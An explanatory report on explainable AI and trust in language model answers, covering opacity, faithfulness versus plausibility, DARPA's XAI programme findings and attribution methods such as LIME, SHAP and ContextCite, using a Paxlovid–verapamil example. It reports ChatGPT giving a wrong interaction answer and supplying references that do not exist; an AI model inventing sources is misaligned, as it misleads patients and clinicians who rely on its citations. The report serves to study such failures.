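# Explainable AI and trust in language model answers: what explanations offer and where they fall short

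## What is opaque about a language model, and what would it mean to trust its answers?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use them, check them or are affected by their decisions. It developed around systems that classify things or choose actions, such as a program that turns a loan application into a risk score. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the AI system most people encounter has been a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. Its readers have to decide whether to believe its answers.

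People who trust a language model's answer may not notice when it is wrong. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT questions that a drug information service had already answered. One was whether Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, interacts with verapamil, a drug that lowers blood pressure. ChatGPT replied that nobody had reported an interaction. Sara Grossman, who led the study, explained that the two drugs can interact and that taking them together may lower blood pressure too far. Her explanation appears in *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a release from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists. She told Fox News she was surprised that ChatGPT could supply a good deal of relevant background within seconds. According to Science-Based Medicine, ChatGPT answered 74% of the 39 questions wrongly, incompletely or not at all.

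### From question to answer, one token at a time

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Almost all current models share a design, the Transformer, whose central operation is self-attention. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give it in one line:

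Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model multiplies each token's list of numbers by three matrices of learned parameters to produce the rows of Q, K and V (queries, keys and values). The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores from getting too large. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's new list of numbers is the weighted sum of the values. In a model that writes text, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. The numbers for "verapamil" can therefore include information from "Paxlovid" a few words earlier, and how much they include depends on the learned parameters.

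After the last layer the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. The probability of an answer made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is therefore a product:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

As a result, an early "No" becomes part of the input the model uses to generate the rest of its answer.

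Training sets the model's parameters. A program runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then usually train the model further on human judgements of its answers. No step in this procedure looks up facts. Some products add a search step that gives the model retrieved pages as extra input text, but the model still writes its answer in the same way.

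### Why the parameters do not explain the answer

Someone who has all the model's parameters can repeat every step of the calculation behind the Paxlovid answer and still be unable to say why the model gave that answer.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives several reasons why neural networks are opaque. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training material, but the algorithm sets the parameter values, so the developers may not know what any one value contributes. The parameters also interact nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one depends on many others. And networks often learn representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual parameters. If a model has anything like the concept "blocks a liver enzyme", it may be spread across many parameters, and a person reading them one at a time would miss it. Zednik points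 out that developers are often the first to ask for an explanation, even though they typically have access to the values.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about water. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and you would still have to find the temperature and the turbulence in it.

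The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined opacity in writing about simulations, and his definition has become a standard starting point for AI as well. He calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements." It is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys leaves open what counts as a relevant element, since that varies with the process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to keep. In Zednik's account of computing systems, an element is, for example, a step between input and output, and it is relevant for a person who knows it and can cite it to explain another step or the output itself.

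On this definition, no system is opaque in itself. ChatGPT is opaque to a patient in one way and to an OpenAI engineer in another, because they would use different elements to explain its behaviour. Zednik uses this relativity to build a framework for matching explanations to the people who need them. He also takes Humphreys' "impossible" to mean impossible given limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce what is essentially opaque.

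Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys' definition is too narrow. Language models give this objection some support, because a person might know every element of a calculation and still not see why it led to a particular output. It would be odd to call that calculation transparent to her. On Zednik's reading, an element is relevant only if the person can use it to explain something, which resolves much of the problem. Opacity is then a person's lack of knowledge of the elements that would explain a system's behaviour.

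Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives three reasons people lack that knowledge: companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical training to understand them, and machine learning at a useful scale works in ways that don't match human reasoning.

Secrecy about a model can hamper even specialists. For *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients through OpenAI's programming interface. They could not find out exactly which version of the model they were using, or whether OpenAI had changed it during the two weeks of testing.

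Lack of expertise is far more common. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. In the survey, 45% said a chatbot responds to a prompt by looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns. The share was about the same among regular users, at 27%.

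Solving one of Burrell's problems can leave the others unsolved. With disclosure, Ceylan and colleagues would have known which model they had, and a short lesson would correct the belief in a database. But Meta has published the parameters of its Llama models, and an engineer with the right training who downloads them still faces the problem of scale, Weinberg's mountain of tape. Most of XAI tries to deal with that problem.

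### Is it true, where did it come from, and what produced it?

A patient who reads that nobody has reported an interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil may want to know whether the two are safe together, which is a question of pharmacology. Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which inhibits an enzyme called CYP3A4 and so interacts with hundreds of drugs, according to Science-Based Medicine. The body uses that enzyme to break down verapamil, so verapamil builds up in the blood when the enzyme is blocked. A pharmacist with a good interaction checker can establish this without knowing or learning anything about ChatGPT.

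The patient may instead want to know where the statement came from. In Grossman's study, ChatGPT supplied references in only eight responses, and according to ASHP, all eight included references that do not exist. Asking the model about its sources is not much better. *Utilizing ChatGPT in Telepharmacy* describes a test in which version 3.5 could not provide any. Version 4.0 listed textbooks, journals and drug databases, and gave reputable examples in one trial but not in the next. Even a stable list would only describe the kind of text such a model learns from, because ordinary training keeps no record linking a generated sentence to particular documents. A real source would not prove the statement true either, since a leaflet can be out of date.

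Why the model produced the answer is a separate question. The training text may have held little about a drug that US regulators first authorised in December 2021, or statements that nobody has reported an interaction may be common after questions phrased like this one. The wording of the answer fits both guesses equally well. Knowing which was right would help OpenAI fix the fault, and in the first case a pharmacist would know to be careful about other new drugs. The patient would still not know whether to take the two pills together.

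A bad process can also give a right answer. A model that replied "yes, they interact" to every pair of drugs would have been right about Paxlovid and verapamil. GPT-5 tended in that direction in the intensive-care study. Ceylan and colleagues asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions, and it listed a median of six per patient, while UpToDate, a standard reference checker, listed a median of zero of any severity. Of GPT-5's 726 alerts, 349 were for combinations for which UpToDate lists no interaction. The study covers one hospital on one day, and Ceylan and colleagues stress that UpToDate is a comparator, not a gold standard, so some of the extra alerts may be correct. Still, when a system warns this often, a correct warning is weak evidence that it detected the particular danger.

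### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude, trustworthiness is a property of the system, and reliance is a person's behaviour. Writers on AI often conflate them. Atakishiyev and colleagues, for example, define trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, which combines attitude and behaviour.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a more careful account. It starts with a definition from sociology, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust in this sense requires a risk that A is aware of. A student who asks ChatGPT about verapamil out of curiosity, with nothing at stake, neither trusts nor distrusts it in this sense.

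Their account applies even if a program does not act in anyone's interest, because it treats all trust in AI as trust that the system will keep to some "contract", which they insist on making explicit. A patient might trust ChatGPT to write clear English and also to report drug interactions correctly. These are separate contracts, and in the Paxlovid case ChatGPT kept only the first.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They imagine a classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation reveals that the classifier is right more often about some kinds of case than others, a user can anticipate when to believe it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

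Fluency is a poor basis for trusting an answer, since a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. This problem remains even with better models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* evaluates three recent models on patients' questions about respiratory illness. Of the 150 first-round answers from each model, 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 contained major factual errors. These figures are much better than Grossman's, though the comparison is loose because the questions differ. But someone who has read thirty sound answers in a row has little reason to suspect the next one.

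A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted when it rests on that ability and unwarranted when it rests on something else, such as polished prose. Reliance means acting on the output, which people can do without trusting it. A night-shift nurse, for example, may act on an answer she doubts because she has no better source. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and *overreliance* is accepting it when it is wrong. Anyone who took Paxlovid with verapamil because of ChatGPT's reply would have over-relied on it. Experimenters can count such decisions, but to measure trust, they mostly have to ask people how they feel. A designer who raises trust without making the system more trustworthy should expect more overreliance.

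### What makes an explanation a good one

Most XAI explanations of language models are post hoc, meaning that they are produced after the model has been trained. For example, a tool might delete the words of the Paxlovid question one at a time and record how much each deletion changes the probability of "No". The model was not designed with that tool in mind. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand from the start, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is also only a claim until someone tests it.

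Their paper separates two qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Suppose the model would have given the same "no interaction" answer about Paxlovid and any other drug, and someone explains the answer by saying that verapamil acts on calcium channels and Paxlovid on a viral enzyme, so neither affects the other. This explanation is plausible because it uses the right vocabulary and the conclusion seems to follow, and few patients would notice that it leaves out ritonavir. But it is unfaithful, because the pharmacology of verapamil had no part in producing the answer. A faithful explanation would be that the name of the second drug made no difference.

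A faithful explanation can be a poor argument for the model's answer, and it is worth having because it exposes that weakness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Oana-Maria Camburu's warning not to confuse a faithful description of a model's decision with a sound argument for the correct solution. Plausibility is no guide to faithfulness or correctness, because under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

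Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights input words as the model's supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any of its decisions.

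Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect anyone to find a strictly faithful explanation, because an explanation that a person can read approximates the model's process and so loses information. For some inputs, the explanation will not match the process. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the intended use.

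## What did the explainable-AI programme set out to do, and what did it find?

Early AI programs, including expert systems that applied rules collected from specialists, could print the steps they had taken. Suppose an expert system had a rule that blocking the enzyme CYP3A4 raises the level of any drug the enzyme breaks down. Given Paxlovid and verapamil, it would warn of an interaction and list the facts and rules behind the warning.

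In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) report that researchers did substantial work on explanations built from such traces, but these still fell short of what users needed. In their view, a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. The imagined trace, for example, contains every step, yet a patient could not tell from it how dangerous the combination is, and a doctor could not tell whether the program has any rules about kidney disease. These systems also proved too brittle for real-world complexity. The machine-learned systems that overtook them performed better but had no readable steps to print.

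DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted explanations from these newer systems. Its programme manager presented the plan to bidders in August 2016 (Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*), and the work ran from May 2017 to 2021, ending more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The programme was meant for end users, people who have to act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst choosing which alerts to pursue or an operator deciding whether to use an autonomous vehicle on the next mission.

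Gunning listed the questions a user would have. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about a single decision. Others are about when the system succeeds, when it fails and how to correct an error. The list also includes "When can I trust you?", which is about many decisions, so an explanation of one decision helps answer it only if the user can learn something from it about the others. DARPA wanted users to trust its systems "appropriately", which includes learning when to distrust them.

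### The assumed trade-off and three ways around it

DARPA assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's briefing has a chart on which deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, scores highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, are at the other end. The chart labels its explainability axis "notional", so the positions are illustrative, not measured. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has disputed that the trade-off holds in general. DARPA aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high, and it funded three strategies.

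*Deep explanation* keeps the neural network but modifies it, or adds to it, to produce explanations people can read. The team at Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, matched individual neurons (the small computing units of a network) to concepts such as wheels. When those neurons responded to a picture, the system could write "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". Another option was training a second network to write explanations, much as existing networks wrote captions for images. Gunning and Aha note that it could write them without identifying the features the first network had used. Its explanation might then be plausible but unfaithful, for example if it mentioned a woodpecker's red crown because the crown is in the picture, even though the first network had ignored it.

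*Interpretable models* have a readable structure from the start, such as rules or causal relations. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of logical and probabilistic models that includes decision trees.

*Model induction* treats the trained system as a black box and infers a simpler model of it by experiment. LIME, still a standard explanation tool, is one example. Another comes from Charles River Analytics, whose team systematically included and removed concepts, recorded the effect on the system's output and built a causal model from the results.

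Eleven teams developed systems for two kinds of task. In data analytics, a system classified items in images, video or text, and an analyst decided which results to use. In autonomy, a system learned by trying actions and favouring those that earned rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. It might fly a simulated drone or play a strategy game, and an operator then decided what to delegate to it. According to DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, these areas combined two important machine-learning approaches with two military needs, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

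### From an explanation to appropriate trust

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the other teams' systems, used IHMC's model of how an explanation might improve a person's decisions.

Suppose a program flags a video for an analyst because it appears to show two trucks loading cargo, and highlights the parts of the picture that led to the flag. Researchers can grade this explanation against criteria set in advance and ask the analyst how clear and useful she finds it. If the explanation works, it changes her mental model, which is her understanding of how the program behaves and where it goes wrong. Researchers can test this by asking her to predict the program's output for a new video, a measure that XAI researchers call simulatability.

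A better mental model should then improve her performance, so that she reports more real events and fewer false alarms. It should also lead to appropriate trust in the program. She may trust or mistrust it at first for poor reasons, but with experience she should learn which flags to accept. Any of these steps can fail. For example, an analyst may like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or understand the program well but have no time to use what she knows.

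Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions:

- The explainable system does the task without showing explanations.
- The same system gives an explanation for every decision or action.
- The system gives only part of each explanation.
- Users work with a leading system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations. The partial explanations help identify which parts of an explanation matter. The conventional system is included because a model redesigned to be explainable might be less accurate, and users might do better with the conventional one.

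DARPA had also hoped for a computational model that would predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. Gunning's 2016 plan had the psychology team deliver the model after 24 months and check it against the results of the second phase. His 2017 update, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, kept that date. The schedule in Gunning and Aha's 2019 article listed a "theoretical model" instead. The IHMC model they present is a diagram of the process above, which shows researchers what to measure but cannot calculate whether an explanation will work.

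The team does not appear to have built the computational version. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, team member William Clancey lists his contributions, which include a literature review, essays on explanation and recommendations for measurement, but no such software. Without that software, developers have to test each new kind of explanation on people.

### What the user studies found

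*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA slide presentation (Turek, 2021), reports 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions, but this preference doesn't show that they decided better. Turek reports that explanations improved performance only on tasks difficult enough for the user to need the help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Turek gives no effect sizes, and his source is a report on the first phase, so these findings indicate little more than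 the direction of the effects. Researchers still know little about the mental effort of interpreting explanations because studies of people making decisions with AI rarely measure it (Cau, 2025).

A designer would want explanations to help when the AI is wrong, since that is when overreliance does harm. But users don't know beforehand which outputs are wrong, so to get this benefit they also have to spend time and attention studying explanations for many correct outputs.

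In one project, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a program's diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by showing radiologists similar images the program had learned from. The radiologists became better at predicting the program's diagnosis than at predicting the condition itself. Being able to predict the diagnosis is useful for checking the program, but it doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right.

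*Two explanations of a game-playing agent.* A study from Oregon State University, whose programme team was led by co-author Alan Fern, looked closely at mental models. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent had to attack one of four areas at each turn. The agent predicted its future score separately for six kinds of reward or penalty, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and added them up:

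Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the six kinds c

Here s is the state of the game, a is a possible attack, and Q is the total score the agent expects from that attack. The agent chose the attack with the highest total. One form of explanation showed the six predictions as bars. These bars are faithful by construction, because the agent uses the same numbers to choose. The other was a saliency map, an image that brightens the parts of the input that most affect the output. To make one, the researchers changed an object, for example from friend to enemy, and measured how much the predictions changed.

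The 124 participants, none of them computer science students, saw bars, maps, both or neither. After 14 turns they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a fault: the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. People who had seen the maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. In a separate test, participants predicted the agent's next move before each turn. Their success varied widely with the situation, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over time.

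Saliency maps also leave much to the viewer's interpretation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), co-written by David Jensen of the Charles River team, found that researchers often drew subjective conclusions from them that no experiment could refute. One such conclusion was that a game-playing agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. The map would show the same bright patch over the diver if the agent had made no such mistake.

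Charles River's team ran into a harder problem with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team's agent played well and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted to explain a turn by saying that the agent was avoiding an enemy and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there, but their tool produced no sensible explanations.

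After much debugging, the researchers suspected that the problem was in the agent, not their tool. To test this, they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even with no enemies at all. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for avoiding anything. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so. Anyone watching the game would have believed the false explanation that the agent was dodging enemies.

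The same team later tested its explanations in a small scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants defended a base and could hand one of their two groups of soldiers to an AI helper. The researchers made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks, under specific conditions such as an odd number of soldiers together with an enemy in the lower left of the map. With explanations, participants understood the helper better and scored higher. Without them, the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement. Some participants moved their own soldiers to draw enemies away from the area where the helper would fail.

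Getting that far took considerable effort, with experimenters leading a tutorial and having participants read explanations aloud and reflect on them. An earlier, more complicated scenario had little success because users could not learn enough about the AI in about an hour. Even in the simpler scenario, some people dismissed the helper as terrible after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. One participant said of the helper, "It is scared of the big enemies." The participants had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, and Druce and colleagues think they brought expectations from commercial game AI, which is designed to behave predictably.

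Explanations carry information from the system to the user. A team at Berkeley also tried the reverse, letting users give advice to a self-driving system. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) gives examples such as "drive slow in a school zone". The system in *Advisable Learning for Self-Driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) learns to control the vehicle with the help of human advice. It also describes its surroundings in words and links the description to an action, as in "I see a pedestrian crossing, so I stop".

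Turek reports that such advice improved safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. Advice can supply knowledge the system did not learn in training, so some of the extra trust may be warranted. People may also trust a system more because they feel they have a say in it, even when their advice makes no difference to the driving.

The programme also produced some evidence against a strict trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Another Berkeley method used an explanation technique to correct some of a classifier's mistakes, by comparing the parts of an image behind each decision with the evidence the classifier had relied on in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, though the network itself was no easier to understand.

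### What carries over to language models

Researchers can evaluate a chatbot in the same way. They can ask whether people like its explanations, whether people can predict its other answers, and whether people reject more of its wrong answers. They can also repeat the Amidar test by changing the drug names in a question about interactions and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

The problem with mental models is likely to affect chatbots too. Many Americans believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Someone who believes this may take an explanation of a wrong answer as a sign that the database has a bad entry, and keep trusting the rest.

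The programme's tasks were much easier to score than a chatbot's answers. The test problems that Gunning and Aha list mostly involve labels, actions or short answers about pictures and videos. None requires the user to judge a long piece of generated prose. Raytheon BBN's system came closest because it answered questions in ordinary language, but those questions were about images or video that the user could look at. A patient who asks a chatbot about Paxlovid and verapamil has nothing comparable to check the answer against.

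The StarCraft researchers could also compare a participant's understanding with the truth, because they had written the helper's failure rules themselves. Nobody has such rules for a language model. Predicting the Oregon State agent's choices was also simpler, because it had only four areas to choose from. A language model can word the same answer in thousands of ways, so researchers must first decide which differences matter.

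A long answer may also contain nine correct statements and one dangerous error, so it would be wrong to accept or reject the whole answer. An explanation would have to direct the reader to the error, which the programme's test problems did not require.

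## Can the standard methods explain a generated answer?

A reader looking for the one dangerous error in a long answer could ask which parts of the input led to each statement. Feature attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Three of the best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, when the output was usually a label or a single number, and they are easiest to follow for outputs of that kind.

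### Scoring the input of a classifier

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works on any classifier that a person can run. One of their examples is a program that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain its output for one post, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the post and deletes randomly chosen words from each.
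2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original post.
4. It fits a simple model to these results. The simple model uses only a few words and predicts the probability by adding up a number for each of them that is present.

The number for a word is its score. In symbols, LIME picks the explanation

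ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the post, f is the classifier, G is the family of simple models, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L is the weighted squared error over the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum, z is a copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words the copy still contains, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight.

The newsgroup classifier labeled 94% of unseen posts correctly. But LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who sees this explanation can tell that the classifier will do badly on posts from elsewhere, which they could not have told from its accuracy.

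Ribeiro and colleagues set LIME's weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a principled choice and took one from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. What a player adds can depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the team could assemble. In their method, SHAP, the players are the features of the input and the winnings are the model's output:

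φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S is a subset that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of the possible orders of adding the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. First, the scores plus a starting value add up to the output. Second, a missing feature gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's fitting procedure return Shapley values, and they call the resulting method Kernel SHAP. The exact calculation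 needs the model's output for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, requires access to the network's internals. It starts from a baseline input x′ that carries no information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way it adds up how sensitive the output F is to each feature:

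IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

These methods can disagree even about a trivial function. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, and the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the first number, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is unique. They offer four new sets of axioms that single it out within a class of methods,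 but a user still has to decide which axioms to care about.

### Choosing what to explain

All three methods need the output to be a number, which a language model sometimes provides. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values to financial text where the model's output is a measure of risk, so the method carries over directly. But when ChatGPT writes a paragraph about Paxlovid and verapamil, someone must first choose a number to represent the paragraph.

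One option is the log-probability of the whole answer. The software keeps the original answer fixed, alters the input, and calculates how probable the same answer would have been:

log P(answer | input) = log P(t₁ | input) + log P(t₂ | input, t₁) + log P(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂) + …

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and this sum counts every token the same way, however much it matters to the reader. Suppose deleting a sentence from the prompt makes the model likely to begin "There are no reports" instead of "No interactions are known". The medical content is the same, but the log-probability of the original wording drops, so the deleted sentence gets a high score. If another deletion makes only "no" less likely, the change affects one token in a hundred-token answer, and changes in phrasing elsewhere can hide it.

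A reader who doubts one sentence of an answer can have the software explain that sentence alone. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by calculating the probability of the sentence given the input and the answer up to that point. This method can miss a source's indirect effect. In the paper's example, a model is given a source with someone's birth year, 1990, and generates, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence depends on the source, and the second follows from the first. The first sentence is still there when the software removes the source, so the source may get no credit for the second.

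The software can also have the model write a new answer to each altered input, then measure how close that answer is in meaning to the original answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried several such measures in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, including BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare two texts. Comparing meaning avoids penalising harmless changes of wording, but the scores depend on which texts the other model rates as similar. It might rate "the drugs interact" and "the drugs do not interact" as close because they share most of their words, even though they mean opposite things.

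Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a clear difference between how log-probability and the text-only measures ranked the parts of the input. How closely the text-only measures agreed with each other depended on the task and model. For example, the rank correlation between BERTScore and a measure based on a summarisation model was 0.75 in one setting and 0.83 in another. Log-probability did well even when the researchers judged its rankings by the other measures, so they recommend it where it is available.

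However, Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners about explanations of news summaries, and more of the practitioners thought the BERTScore version was faithful. The researchers acknowledge that the survey measures perception. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, the survey is evidence about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

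### Two sentences that state the same fact

Even with the number settled, methods can give very different scores. Suppose a chatbot's search step retrieves two pages. Sentence A, from one page, and sentence B, from the other, both state that Paxlovid raises the level of verapamil in the blood. The model answers that the drugs interact. These are invented log-probabilities for that answer, with the probabilities they correspond to:

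| Sentences in the context | Log-probability | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −6.0 | 0.25% |
| A only | −1.0 | 37% |
| B only | −1.0 | 37% |
| A and B | −0.9 | 41% |

The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time and records the drop. Removing A leaves B in place:

Leave-one-out score of A = −0.9 − (−1.0) = 0.1

B also gets 0.1. The two scores add up to 0.2, although the sentences together raised the log-probability by 5.1.

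The Shapley value considers both orders in which the sentences could arrive. If A comes first, it adds −1.0 − (−6.0) = 5.0. If it comes second, it adds −0.9 − (−1.0) = 0.1. With two features, the fraction in the formula is ½ for each case:

Shapley value of A = ½ × 5.0 + ½ × 0.1 = 2.55

B gets the same, and the two add up to 5.1. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) argues that any reasonable ranking of passages should treat equal contributors equally and divide the full total among the passages, and Shapley values do both.

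The gap arises because leave-one-out never removes both sentences at once. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme case with a team of language-model agents. When the agents are fully redundant, the team's value is 14 with or without any one of them, so every agent's score is 14 − 14 = 0.

The leave-one-out score of 0.1 correctly measures only how much the log-probability would fall if the chatbot lost this page and kept the other. Someone may read it as "this page is irrelevant" and throw both away. The Shapley score of 2.55 prevents that mistake, but a reader may wrongly infer from it that losing one page would lower the log-probability by 2.55. That would be true if the two sentences stated *different* facts, each adding 2.55 whether or not the other was there. Because the Shapley scores are the same in both cases,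 the reader has to use the four log-probabilities in the table to distinguish them.

The scores don't depend on whether the claims about the drugs are true. If both pages falsely stated that the drugs do not interact, the model answered accordingly, and the four log-probabilities were the same, each sentence would still get scores of 0.1 and 2.55. A reader can use a high score to decide which sentence to check.

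### Keeping the number of runs down

A context of two sentences has four versions to try, because each sentence can be kept or removed. That number doubles with each added sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one dataset that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used have 166 sentences on average and up to 872. Leave-one-out needs a run of the model for every sentence, and exact Shapley values, which require every version, are infeasible to compute.

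ContextCite reduces the number of runs with a procedure close to LIME's. It makes random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and calculates the probability p of the original statement under each version. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which is easier to predict with a sum because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a simple model that predicts this value by adding up the weights of the sentences kept. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the scores. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every version the same influence on the fit, however many sentences are missing.

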